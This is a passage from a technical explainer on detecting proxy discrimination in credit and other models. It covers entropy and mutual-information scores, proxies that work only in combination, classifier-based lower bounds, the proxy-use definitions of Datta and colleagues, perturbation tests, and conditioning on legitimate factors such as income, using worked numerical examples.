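The share of entropy is the same for men and women because a yes/no column for one sex is the other's column with the answers swapped. The remaining columns show which people the feature exposes. They also show that occupation's most revealing value applies to very few women, so most of occupation's 16% must come from its other values.

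In Sharma's simulation, this rule would flag the rare value because of its Bayes factor, even though the value removes only 3% of the entropy. It would flag the band that straddles two bins because of the share of entropy the band removes. It would not flag the weak smooth feature on either measure.

Neither cut-off has legal authority. The 5% cut-off falls in the gap between the four strongest pairs in the Adult data and the rest, but another table may have no such gap. The reviewer should choose both cut-offs before seeing the results and keep the underlying figures, so that a regulator who prefers a Bayes factor of 10 can apply it without repeating the analysis.

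## Features that reveal a protected attribute only in combination

Suppose a table has two columns that each record a coin toss for every applicant. Applicants whose two tosses match belong to one group, and those whose tosses differ belong to the other. Each column alone has zero mutual information with the protected attribute S, because heads and tails are each split evenly between the groups. Together, the two columns determine every applicant's group, so they have one bit (0.693 nats) of mutual information with S, which is all of its entropy. A review that scores one column at a time would therefore flag neither column.

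The boys' school that became co-educational, which Weerts and colleagues use as their example of a complex proxy, works in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the table records where they went to school and when they graduated:

| Applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the school before it admitted girls | 50 | 0 |
| Attended the school afterwards | 75 | 75 |
| Went elsewhere, graduated in the earlier period | 150 | 200 |
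| Went elsewhere, graduated in the later period | 225 | 225 |

Graduation date alone gives no information about sex, since both periods have equal numbers of men and women. Attendance at the school gives 0.008 nats, about 1% of the entropy of sex. The two columns together give 0.038 nats, or 5.5%. The rule at the end of the previous section sends a feature for review if it removes 5% of the entropy or has a Bayes factor of 19. Neither column would be sent for review on its own, but the combination passes both cut-offs because all 50 of the early graduates are men, which gives a Bayes factor of about 26 even on the cautious estimate.

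A reviewer who knows the school's history can replace the two columns with one that records whether a person attended while the school was single-sex. That column alone gives 0.036 nats. But Weerts and colleagues point out that the right transformation is hard to guess in advance, and give location data as an example. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is enough to separate the men's and women's toilets in one building, and nobody could list every such place beforehand.

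### Synergy and redundancy

Synergy is information about the protected attribute S that two features give together but neither gives alone, while redundancy is information that both features give. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) illustrates synergy with the digits of a ZIP code, which may reveal little about race individually but a lot together, and redundancy with ZIP code and county.

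They split the joint mutual information of two features, A and B, into four parts, none of which can be negative:

I(A,B;S) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

The score of A alone contains the information unique to A plus the redundancy, and likewise for B. Adding the two scores therefore counts the redundancy twice and leaves out the synergy:

I(A,B;S) − I(A;S) − I(B;S) = synergy − redundancy

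For the school and the graduation date, the difference is 0.038 − 0.008 − 0 = 0.030 nats, so synergy dominates. Adding the scores of separate columns can also overstate what they reveal together, because it counts shared information twice. In the invented city with two postal codes, the code gives 0.368 nats about race. If the lender's table also records each applicant's nearest branch, and each code has its own branch, the branch column gives 0.368 nats too. The scores add up to 0.736 nats, which is more than the entropy of race (0.693), but the two columns together still give only 0.368.

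The errors from redundancy and synergy can also cancel out. Hamman and Dutta give an example in which the attribute consists of three independent coin tosses, so it has eight equally common groups and three bits of entropy. One feature contains the first two tosses and a scrambled version of the third. The other contains the second toss and the key to the scrambling. The features score two bits and one bit separately and three bits together, so adding their scores gives the right total even though there is one bit of redundancy (the second toss) and one bit of synergy (the third). Removing the second feature would lower the joint score from three bits to two, because the first feature would still contain the second toss but the third could not be recovered without the key.

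Separating synergy from redundancy requires a definition of unique information. Hamman and Dutta measure the unique information A has about S as the lowest value of I(A;S|B) across all joint distributions with the same contingency tables of S with A and S with B. For the two coins at the start of this section, this value is zero because both tables are also consistent with two columns that together carry no information about S, so the whole bit is synergy. A review rarely needs the full split, but it does need the joint score, because a model receives all the columns at once.

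### Why counting breaks down

With two or three columns, a reviewer can calculate the joint score by treating each combination of values as a category and applying the single-column methods. This becomes unreliable with more columns because the number of combinations grows too fast. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants in two equal-sized groups, and every column has ten equally common values. Three columns make 1,000 combinations, with an average of ten people in each. If the columns are unrelated to S, chance alone makes them appear to remove about 8% of its entropy. A fourth column reduces the average to one person per combination and raises the apparent share to about 63%. With ten columns, nearly every applicant has a unique combination, so the columns appear to reveal S completely, as an account number would.

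The Miller-Madow correction fails at this point because it assumes that each category contains many people. A permutation test would still be valid, but it has little power when almost every combination contains only one person, because the mutual information is as high in the shuffled tables as in the real one.

### Predicting the protected attribute with a classifier

The usual substitute is to train a classifier, a model that predicts which group each person belongs to, and to measure how well it does on people it has not seen. Weerts and colleagues recommend this for complex proxies and note that an earlier test for disparate impact, by Michael Feldman and colleagues, took a similar approach. To turn the result into nats, a reviewer can proceed as follows:

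1. Divide the people in the table at random into a training set and a held-out set, keeping all of one person's applications in the same set.
2. Train the classifier on the training set to predict S from all the features that the lending model receives.
3. For each person in the held-out set, record the probability that the classifier gave to that person's actual group.
4. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. This is the log loss.
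5. Calculate H(S) from the group shares and subtract the log loss.

If the classifier gave someone's actual group a probability of 90%, that person adds 0.11 to the sum before averaging. A probability of 5% adds 3.0, so confident mistakes raise the average much more.

The result is a lower bound on I(X;S), the mutual information between S and all the features together. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) gives a short proof. The log loss equals H(S|X) plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. That divergence is never negative, so the log loss is at least H(S|X), and therefore

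H(S) − log loss ≤ H(S) − H(S|X) = I(X;S)

Suppose the protected group makes up a fifth of the applicants, so that H(S) is 0.50 nats, and the classifier's log loss is 0.35 nats. The features then reveal at least 0.15 nats about group membership, or 30% of its entropy, and possibly much more.

The log loss must be measured on held-out data because a flexible classifier can memorise its training set and reach a log loss near zero there, which would put the bound near H(S) for any table. The average on held-out data still varies by chance. To estimate how much, the reviewer can calculate each person's gain, which is the loss from guessing by group shares alone minus the classifier's loss, and apply the formula for the standard error of a mean. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.6 across 5,000 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.17 nats.

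If a model gives someone's actual group a probability of zero, the log loss becomes infinite. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) suggests setting a minimum probability, which caps the loss. With a minimum of 1%, each person's loss is at most 4.6 nats. The same paper shows that samples of realistic size cannot give reliable lower bounds on large entropies, but that the log loss does not have this problem. For proxies, H(S) is easy to estimate because S has only a few groups, so the difference between H(S) and the log loss is reliable too.

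The method needs recorded values of S. If S is a BISG estimate and the features include the address, the classifier will partly relearn the BISG formula, and the bound will apply to estimated race rather than actual race.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured joint capacity in seven public datasets in nearly this way, but scored the classifier by AUC instead of log loss. In the Adult data, a logistic regression predicted sex from the other columns with an AUC of 0.93. For race, the AUC was 0.69 in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and 0.68 in Folktables, which is drawn from a US census survey. AUC does not depend on group size, but it cannot be converted into nats, so these results cannot be compared with the scores of single columns.

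They also tested whether joint capacity matters for a model trained on biased labels. They relabelled a fifth of the high-income women in the Adult training data as low-income, then tested the model on unaltered data. The share of high earners that the model recognised was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men before the relabelling and 21 points lower after it. When they did the same to the disadvantaged racial group in Folktables, the gap stayed at 5 points. In the other datasets, label bias also generally did more damage when proxies were strong, though eight pairs of dataset and attribute are limited evidence for a general rule.

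### What a weak classifier misses

A low bound doesn't show that the features contain little information about S. Given the two coin-toss columns, a logistic regression without interaction terms can do no better than predict a probability of 50% for everyone. Its log loss is 0.693, so the bound is zero even though the columns together determine S. Similarly, the AUC of 0.69 for race in COMPAS came from a linear classifier, and a more flexible one might recover more.

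*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines "V-information" as how much X lowers the best log loss that models in a chosen family, V, can achieve. If V contains every possible model, V-information is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise it can be much lower. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with a secret as the plain text has, but nobody without the key can use it. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. For example, the column for attendance at the single-sex school adds no information to the original two columns, but it lets a linear model use the information they contain.

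Testing with the wrong type of classifier can miss information about a protected attribute, as an experiment by Xu and colleagues shows. Some methods transform a table so that a classifier can no longer recover the protected attribute from it. In the experiment, which used Adult and two other datasets, the type of neural network used in the transformation recovered little about the attribute from the transformed data, but other types usually recovered more.

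The reviewer's classifier should therefore be at least as flexible as the model the lender deploys. Weerts and colleagues suggest using the same class of model, so that the test can detect any kind of relationship the deployed model can. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't always enough. A lender may train its credit model on millions of applications but know the race of only a few thousand applicants, which leaves the classifier far less data for learning a subtle combination. Trying several classifiers helps, provided that the reviewer picks the best one on one set of people and calculates the final bound on another. Using the same people for both would exaggerate the bound.

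### Finding the combination responsible

A bound of 30% doesn't show whether the information comes from one column or fifty. Greedy search is the simplest way to find out. It starts with the column that has the highest mutual information with S, then repeatedly adds the column with the highest conditional mutual information given those already chosen. It stops when the next gain is no larger than chance would produce. By the chain rule, the gains add up to the joint score of the chosen columns. When the joint table becomes too sparse, the reviewer can estimate each gain from the fall in a classifier's log loss after adding the column, but this estimate is a difference between two lower bounds and is not itself a bound.

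Greedy search handles redundancy well, because the branch column adds no information once the postal code is in the set. But it can miss synergy entirely, because the coin-toss columns both score zero at the start, so there is no basis for picking either.

Working backwards has the opposite weakness. The reviewer starts with all the columns, removes one at a time, retrains the classifier and measures the rise in log loss. Removing either coin column raises it from zero to 0.693 nats, which exposes the pair. Removing the postal code while the branch column remains doesn't change the loss, so both look harmless. Searching in both directions catches most of what either would miss. Ceccon and colleagues also removed columns one by one until their classifier did no better than chance. However, they always removed the column most correlated with the protected attribute, so a pair like the coins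 would be among the last removed.

Subgroup discovery, which Weerts and colleagues propose for this purpose, searches for descriptions of people instead of sets of columns. A description is a list of conditions, such as "attended this school and graduated before this year", and the search looks for those that single out members of a protected group, perhaps giving more weight to the ones that cover more people. Checking every description is usually impossible. With 500 possible conditions there are 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. Beam search keeps only the best descriptions at each length, say 100, and extends each by one more condition, so it checks about 50,000 descriptions per step. A lawyer can read the resulting rule, but beam search, like greedy search, can miss a combination when none of its conditions looks promising alone.

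### Learning rules from the table

Program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a set of examples, can also find such rules. Gonçalves, Gouveia and colleagues used a rule-based form of it in *Proxy Attribute Discovery in Machine Learning Datasets via Inductive Logic Programming*. Their tool turns each row of the table into logical facts and searches a random sample of rows for if-then rules that predict the protected attribute. It then checks the rules against the whole table and keeps those that pass three thresholds. By default, more than 85% of the people who match a rule must belong to the group it predicts, the rule must match more than 15% of that group, and its correct predictions must cover more than 10% of the table.

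On ten public datasets, the tool found 7 rules at the strictest thresholds, 15 at the default and 83 at the loosest. It found nearly all of the 14 proxies expected from earlier research at one setting or another. The exceptions were in COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, where the rules covered too few people to meet the thresholds. The tool also found cut-offs in numerical columns without anyone choosing bins. In data on fire department promotions, for instance, 94% of people with a combined exam score above 79 were white, compared with about 57% of the whole table.

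One rule for the Adult dataset combines two features to predict that people born in the United States who have a bachelor's degree are white, with 92% accuracy. However, 88% of all US-born respondents are white, as are 85.5% of all respondents. The odds that a person is white are only about twice as high among those who match the rule as in the whole table, a Bayes factor of about 2. A rule that predicted that everyone is white would pass all three default thresholds. The tool also found a link between marital status and race, which the researchers cite as a success because an earlier method had missed it, but its accuracy of about 87% is barely above the 85.5% base rate.

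The same problem appears in the German credit data, where the tool flagged nearly every column at the loosest thresholds. This is probably because almost everyone in that table is recorded as a foreign worker, one of the two protected attributes tested. Replacing the accuracy threshold with a Bayes factor would remove most of these rules, and the method would still state each combination in words, which is what makes it useful.

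### The cost in false alarms

Each additional combination tested is another chance of a false positive. At the 5% level, testing the 124,750 pairs of conditions would produce more than 6,000 false positives in a table whose features are unrelated to S. Weerts and colleagues warn of this risk, which grows with each additional protected attribute and subgroup. The Bonferroni correction would require about 2.5 million shuffles per pair before any pair could reach significance.

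It takes less computation to shuffle S, repeat the entire search and record the best score, then do this a few hundred times. A combination found in the original data has to beat the best score from 95% of the shuffled searches. Alternatively, the reviewer can search one half of the table and test only the best 20 combinations on the other half, where the Bonferroni level is a manageable 0.0025. Both methods will often miss real combinations that cover few people.

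Some joint proxies can't be reduced to a few columns. Suppose a table has 100 yes/no columns, each "yes" for 55% of women and 45% of men but otherwise unrelated to the others. Each column removes 0.7% of the entropy of sex, and a guess based on one column is right 55% of the time. All 100 together remove about half of the entropy, and a guess based on them is right about 84% of the time. A search of pairs or triples would find nothing remarkable, but a classifier would easily detect the pattern. Software that looks for proxies inside a model can have the same problem. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a detector that misses cases where many weak proxies have a large influence only in total.

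Sharma's test covers only single features, and Sharma expects complex proxies to be hard to avoid in lending. If creditworthiness differs between groups, the features that predict it will together reveal something about group membership. Sharma would leave such proxies to disparate-impact testing. That is reasonable when the information is spread thinly over a hundred columns, since a reviewer has no particular column or rule to object to. It is less convincing for the single-sex school, where two columns pick out a group made up entirely of men. Weerts and colleagues think courts will probably accept at least some complex proxies of this kind as grounds for a direct discrimination claim, though how many features a court would combine is an open question.

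## Checking whether the model uses a flagged feature

All the scores so far are calculated from the applicants' data and don't depend on the model. In the invented city, the postal code removes 53% of the entropy of race whether the lender's model relies on it heavily, ignores it or approves everybody. Weerts and colleagues give two reasons why a model might ignore a strong proxy. The feature may not help predict the outcome, or the table may contain more informative features, so a training method that penalises complexity may drop the proxy.

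A model can also use a proxy without harming the group. In a European direct discrimination case, the claimant has to show worse treatment, such as a lower score or a refusal, and the courts generally ask whether the proxy significantly influenced it. The proxy need not be the main cause, but it has to be more than part of the background. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employee of a women-only gym who loses her job for stealing from a bag in the changing room. Being a woman gave her access to the room, but the gym dismissed her for the theft.

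### A definition of proxy use

In 2017 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for finding proxies inside a model. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate the problem with a bank that lends in two white ZIP codes, w1 and w2, and two Black ones, b1 and b2. Suppose that each code has the same number of applicants, all of one race, and that half the applicants in each code have shown a high interest in borrowing. Here are two possible models, the second adapted from an example the researchers call masked proxy use:

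- The harmless model offers loans to everyone in w1 and b1 and to nobody else.
- The masked model offers loans to people with high interest in the white codes and to people with low interest in the Black codes.

Both models make offers to half of each racial group, so the decision reveals nothing about race, while ZIP code reveals it completely. But under the masked model, white applicants who want loans get them and Black applicants who want loans don't. The two cases can be told apart only by examining how each model calculates its decisions.

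Datta and colleagues therefore look at components. A component is any part of the calculation that feeds into the rest, such as a single feature, a condition like "is the ZIP code w1 or w2?", or a whole branch of a decision tree. A model has proxy use of S if at least one component, C, reaches a threshold on each of two measures. The first is association:

association = I(C;S) / H(C,S)

H(C,S) is the joint entropy of the component C and the protected attribute S. Association is 0 if C and S are independent and 1 only if each determines the other. The second measure, influence, is the probability that the decision changes when C is replaced with its value for another person chosen at random and everything else stays the same.

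Dividing by the joint entropy instead of H(S) helps identify which part of a column corresponds to race. The ZIP code has an association of only 0.5, because knowing someone's race still leaves two possible codes, while the condition "w1 or w2" has an association of 1. However, detailed columns score low, as they do when dividing by the average of the two entropies. With 1,000 ZIP codes of equal size, each home to a single race, the association would be about 0.10. In the Adult data, relationship has an association of 0.15 with sex, and "husband or not" has 0.21, so a reviewer cannot reuse a threshold meant for the share of entropy.

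### Searching a small decision tree

The detection algorithm lists every component in the model, calculates both measures for each, and reports those that pass both thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for association and 0.1 for influence. For the masked model, written as a decision tree that first asks whether the ZIP code is w1 or w2 and then asks about interest, the results are:

| Component | Association with race | Influence on the offer |
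|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Is the ZIP code w1 or w2?" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Is interest high?" (both places) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Branch for the white codes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Branch for the Black codes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Whole tree | 0 | 0.5 |

The algorithm reports only the condition on the white ZIP codes. In the harmless model, the condition "w1 or b1" has the same influence but an association of zero, so the algorithm reports nothing.

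The result depends on how someone wrote the model down. A tree that asks "is it w1?" and then "is it w2?" can make exactly the same offers as the masked model, but each of these conditions has an association of only 0.21, so the algorithm would report nothing. Datta and colleagues knew that their definition depended on the model's text, and they proved that some such dependence is unavoidable. They wanted a definition with four properties:

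- Using the protected attribute itself counts as proxy use.
- Replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it makes no difference.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- Features independent of the attribute never count as proxies.

No definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have all four properties. Their method therefore suits a lender checking its own model honestly, but it offers little protection against a lender that wants to hide something.

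### Proxies built from innocuous columns

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, tried the method on four public datasets, treating a different piece of personal information as protected in each:

| Data | Prediction | Protected information | Component found | Researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High income | Marital status | Relationship; after its removal, a mix of age, sex and capital loss | Unacceptable |
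| 1987 Indonesian survey | Contraceptive use | Religion | Low education | Potentially concerning |
| Secondary-school students | Poor grades | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable |
| US household panel | Student loans; credit cards | Health status | Number of children; income | First possibly inappropriate, second justifiable |

The Adult result is the most useful for a lender. The researchers left marital status out of the training data, and the tree used the relationship column, which is almost a more detailed version of it. They then deleted relationship and trained the tree again. The new tree contained a condition that selected people of one particular sex who were aged 31 or under and had capital losses of at most $1,882.50. This condition had an association of 0.1 with marital status and an influence of 0.1. If marital status helps predict income, the training algorithm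 can reduce its error by using any combination of columns that partly recovers it.

An association of 0.1 is modest. With a yes/no component and two groups of equal size, the component matches the group for about 75% of people. But a reviewer who scored single columns might not have thought of combining age with capital losses. Searching the model is also easier than searching the data for complex proxies, because the reviewer has to check only the combinations that the model calculates.

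*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* adds two smaller cases. In the promotion exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a lawsuit by firefighters in New Haven, the whole decision rule had an association of 0.044 with race, while the parts for lieutenants and captains had 0.051 and 0.060, so combining the two ranks partly hid the link. In Japanese credit data on 125 people, the condition "jobless" had an association of 0.020 with sex. The whole tree had 0.005, which is about what chance would produce in so small a table.

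The researchers also inserted a proxy for alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted grades. The algorithm found it every time. They then removed it by replacing parts of the tree with constants. The more influential the proxy had been, the more decisions this changed.

These experiments used decision trees, random forests and linear models. Datta and colleagues expected deep neural networks to need new techniques. Even in a logistic regression, the number of components grows exponentially with the number of features.

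### Weighted sums as proxies

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a faster method for models that add up weighted features. A component can include any fraction, from 0 to 1, of each weighted feature. They measure association as the squared correlation between the component and S, and influence as the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's score.

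Taking a fraction of a model's term can reveal a stronger proxy than using only whole terms. Let S be +1 for one group and −1 for another of equal size, and let N be an independent coin toss that gives +1 or −1. A model has two features, X1 = S + N and X2 = S − N, and its score is X1 + 2·X2. Each feature has an association of 0.5 with the group. Adding the first term of the score to half of the second gives X1 + X2 = 2S, a perfect proxy for the group. Its variance is 4 and the variance of the score is 10, so its influence is 0.4.

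Yeom and colleagues use optimisation to find the most influential component of a model among those whose association with the protected attribute exceeds a given threshold. This took less than a second on their data. The fast version of the method overstated influence three- to fourfold in one test, but it never misses a proxy.

They first tested a Chicago police score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, using records of 290,085 people. They had no access to the police model, so they trained a regression that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.03, the highest influence was 0.11. Among those with an association above 0.05, the highest influence was less than 0.01. These are weak proxies, though other proxies could account for some of the unexplained 20%.

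In the second test, a model predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up. A component combining 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another component had an influence of 14.5, which was possible because other terms in the model cancelled most of its effect. That figure is hard to interpret as evidence that the model uses the component, because regressions often give near-duplicate columns large weights with opposite signs. A component can then vary a great deal while the score barely changes.

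### Changing a feature from outside

Many reviewers cannot inspect the model, for example because a vendor owns it, but can submit applications and see the results. They can change the suspected proxy, keep everything else the same and check whether the decision changes. Weerts and colleagues suggest doing this for each person who may have suffered discrimination. For a numerical feature, a reviewer can plot the person's score across the feature's range. To measure the feature's influence over all applicants, the reviewer replaces each applicant's value with that of another applicant chosen at random and counts how many decisions change.

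The test is unreliable when features are correlated. If a reviewer changes "Husband" to "Own child" but leaves marital status as "married", the new row may be unlike any in the training data, and the model's prediction for it may be arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates this with two correlated features whose values lie close to a diagonal line. Shuffling one of them scatters the points over the whole square, and a random forest then appears to depend on that feature more than it should.

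The test can also understate how much a model uses a feature. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone whose postal code or nearest branch is in district B. If both are in district B, changing only the postal code has no effect, because the branch still triggers the refusal. Changing both shows that the decision depends on district.

One remedy is to swap values only between people whose other features are similar. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the test then measures what the feature adds to the others. Two near-duplicate columns can therefore both look unused. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restrictions that keep the altered rows close to real ones, and reports that they identify the important features much better than unrestricted swaps. One of its methods uses the rank order of values, so it does not suit postal codes,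 which have no meaningful order.

For postal codes, it is simpler to change related columns together by copying all their values from one real applicant. Correlation may be a poor way to choose those columns. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) pairs each protected attribute with the most relevant other feature, and in most cases its causal method selected a different feature than a correlation-based method did.

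Some researchers would also count indirect influence. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives a lot of weight to years of programming but almost none to an applicant's degree subject, so changing the subject alone barely affects the score. But someone who had studied computer science would probably also have programmed for longer, so the subject affects the score indirectly. Measuring this effect requires assumptions about what causes what, and reviewers with different assumptions will get different answers.

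Many explanation tools use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds to every possible subset of the others. SHAP, a common program for calculating them, fills in the features missing from each subset with values from a background sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different samples can give different explanations of the same decision. A model can also rely on a proxy when the protected attribute's Shapley value is zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example in which the attribute equals the square of another feature, and the model uses only that feature.

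Testing the model can also reveal features that a mutual information screen would not flag. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) searched a credit-scoring decision tree for the features behind its unequal treatment of men and women and found six candidates. One was whether the applicant had a telephone, which was only weakly associated with gender.

### When only the prices are public

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examine a test that needs only prices from the model. The auditor fits one regression of price on the suspected proxy and the accepted risk factors, and a second that also includes the protected attribute. If the proxy's coefficient changes, the first estimate included part of the protected attribute's effect.

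The researchers applied the test to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for the same imaginary driver in 923 ZIP codes. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for average losses per insured vehicle in each area, and the protected attribute was whether at least half the residents were non-white. With the usual formula for the standard error, no insurer's shift was significant. That formula assumes the two coefficients are independent, although both are estimated from the same prices. The corrected formula reduced the standard error by 92% on average, and all 34 shifts became significant. Sixteen insurers also met the researchers' second condition, a shift of more than 10%.

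The shifts show that prices followed the racial make-up of an area beyond what this one measure of risk would explain. The correction is valuable, but the result is not evidence that an insurer's model used the loss figure. The state calculated that figure from 2012–2014 data, while the premiums date from 2017, and the insurers may have relied on their own loss records.

### Explaining one person's decision

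A refused applicant wants to know about one decision, not the whole model. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Their algorithm starts with everything known about the person and removes one fact at a time, putting a fact back if the decision could change without it.

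Sonna and Grastien's example uses a simplified version of a German credit dataset with ten yes/no features. The model rates a man called Yahya a good risk, and the explanation consists of his age, savings, loan duration, marital status (single) and reason for borrowing (a car). Sex is not part of the explanation, but the explanation can apply only to men because the data contain no single women borrowing for a car. They call a decision biased if every explanation for it either includes the protected attribute or fits only one group.

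This definition depends only on the decisions for real applicants, so rewriting a decision tree in an equivalent form cannot change the result. It also distinguishes the bank's two models if each ZIP code has its own yes/no column. Under the harmless model, one explanation for an offer in w1 is "lives in neither w2 nor b2", which fits both races. Under the masked model, every explanation for that offer rules out both Black codes, so the decision is biased under this definition.

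Sonna and Grastien nevertheless conclude that the model treated Yahya fairly, because a woman who was not single but had the same age, savings and loan duration would also get a good rating. They accept that a biased explanation may sometimes be necessary for fairness. Their conclusion depends on treating the two sets of facts as equivalent, a choice that needs justification.

The researchers tested only a single-layer neural network, as a proof of concept, and leave larger tests to future work. The main obstacle is the rule about single women, which comes from gaps in the data. In a table with many columns, many combinations will fit one group by chance. A lender would need rules it can defend on other grounds, such as that every husband is a man.

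## Telling a stand-in from a legitimate predictor

A lender may find that a feature predicts race and that its model uses the feature, but still not know why the feature helps predict repayment. Income is the usual example. People with higher incomes default less often, and average incomes differ between racial groups, so income has mutual information with both repayment and race. Features that depend on income, such as savings and credit history, do too. Removing all of these columns would leave the lender little to judge applicants by.

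### Subtracting what income explains

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are Black and half are white, and that 30% of the Black applicants and 70% of the white applicants have high incomes. One column records whether a person has a savings account. Regardless of race, 80% of high earners and 20% of everyone else have one. So 38% of the Black applicants (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 62% of the white applicants have an account, and the column's mutual information with race is 0.029 nats, or 4% of the entropy of race.

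A reviewer can check whether income explains this link by calculating the conditional mutual information, I(X;S|E), with income as the accepted factor E. Among the 500 high earners, 120 of the 150 Black applicants and 280 of the 350 white applicants have a savings account. Black applicants therefore make up 30% of high earners and 70% of other applicants, with or without an account. Within each income level, the account gives no information about race, so I(X;S|E) is zero.

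Suppose another column records who holds a loyalty card from a supermarket chain with most of its shops in white neighbourhoods. At every income level, 38% of Black applicants and 62% of white applicants have the card. Its contingency table with race is identical to that of the savings account, so it also scores 0.029 nats. But its mutual information with race given income is still 0.024 nats, so income explains the savings account's association with race but not the card's.

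In real data, income takes many values, so the reviewer has to group it into bands. If the bands are wide, people at the top of a band may be both more often white and more likely to have savings, so some mutual information between race and savings remains even when income explains the whole link. If the bands are narrow, chance produces more of the score, because the upward bias is that of a single table multiplied by the number of bands. A permutation test still works if the reviewer shuffles race separately within each band.

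### When the accepted factor carries the discrimination

In this example, income gives 0.082 nats of information about race, nearly three times as much as the savings account does. By the chain rule, the two columns together also give 0.082 nats. Conditioning on income therefore justifies using the savings account only if the lender may use income.

The data cannot show whether E, the variable being conditioned on, is itself a legitimate predictor. Suppose that E is a rating by loan officers, who rated 70% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants "good" although their finances were the same. The bank then offered an overdraft to 80% of the people with a good rating and 20% of the rest, regardless of race. The overdraft column has zero mutual information with race given the rating, yet its whole link to race comes from the officers' bias. The numbers could be the same if the ratings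 reflected real differences in finances.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses a famous case that requires the same judgement. Graduate admissions at Berkeley had a lower overall admission rate for women than for men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. This clears the university only if department choice is a legitimate explanation. Someone who thinks the university steered women towards crowded departments would say the adjustment hides the problem.

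Conditioning on E also lowers the maximum possible score, because I(X;S|E) cannot exceed H(S|E), the uncertainty about race that remains once E is known. The more E reveals about race, the lower this limit is, and the less any other column will look like a proxy. In the invented city with two postal codes, a reviewer who accepted the postal code as legitimate could never find more than 0.325 nats in any other column.

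Writing about US credit regulation in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) point out that lenders rely on recorded columns because nobody can observe qualities such as financial stability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has estimated how much belonging to a protected group raises the chance of denial with "legitimate credit characteristics" held constant. Calling a characteristic legitimate assumes that it measures the underlying quality equally well for every group. Kumar and colleagues say that anyone who offers such a test as evidence has to defend that assumption.

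### Links that conditioning creates

Conditioning can also make an unrelated column look like a proxy. Tschantz's example is the language someone speaks at home, which predicts much better whether they are an immigrant once the country is known. The two coin-toss columns from the section on combinations are the extreme case.

Lenders can create such a link without meaning to, since they know who repaid only among the people they approved. Suppose that half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants have high savings, so savings and race are independent. The lender approved every white applicant but only those Black applicants who had high savings. Among the 750 people approved, everyone with low savings is white, and the mutual information between savings and race is 0.174 nats, or 27% of the entropy of race. A reviewer who tested only the borrowers' table would call savings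 a proxy, although the link comes entirely from the earlier decisions. A model trained on that table could still exploit the link.

### Features that predict because of their link to race

Another approach is to ask why a feature helps predict the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat proxy discrimination as the kind of disparate impact in which a practice's usefulness derives "at least in part" from the fact that it disproportionately harms one group. Whoever uses the practice need not intend this or know about it.

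Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, although most members are Black, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race. One column can therefore be a proxy for one protected attribute and merely correlated with another.

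In the language of mutual information, this test looks at I(X;Y|S), where Y is the outcome, such as repayment. If X predicts Y only through its link to S, the result is zero. Suppose that in the lender's table 90% of high earners and 70% of the others repay, whatever their race:

| | Savings account | Loyalty card |
|---|---|---|
| Information about race | 0.029 nats | 0.029 nats |
| Information about race, given income | 0 | 0.024 nats |
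| Repayment rate with and without it | 86% and 74% | 81% and 79% |
| Gap in repayment within each racial group | 11 points | 0 |
| Gap in repayment at the same income | 0 | 0 |

The loyalty card predicts repayment only because it correlates with race, and race correlates with income. The savings account is directly related to income, so it still predicts repayment within each racial group.

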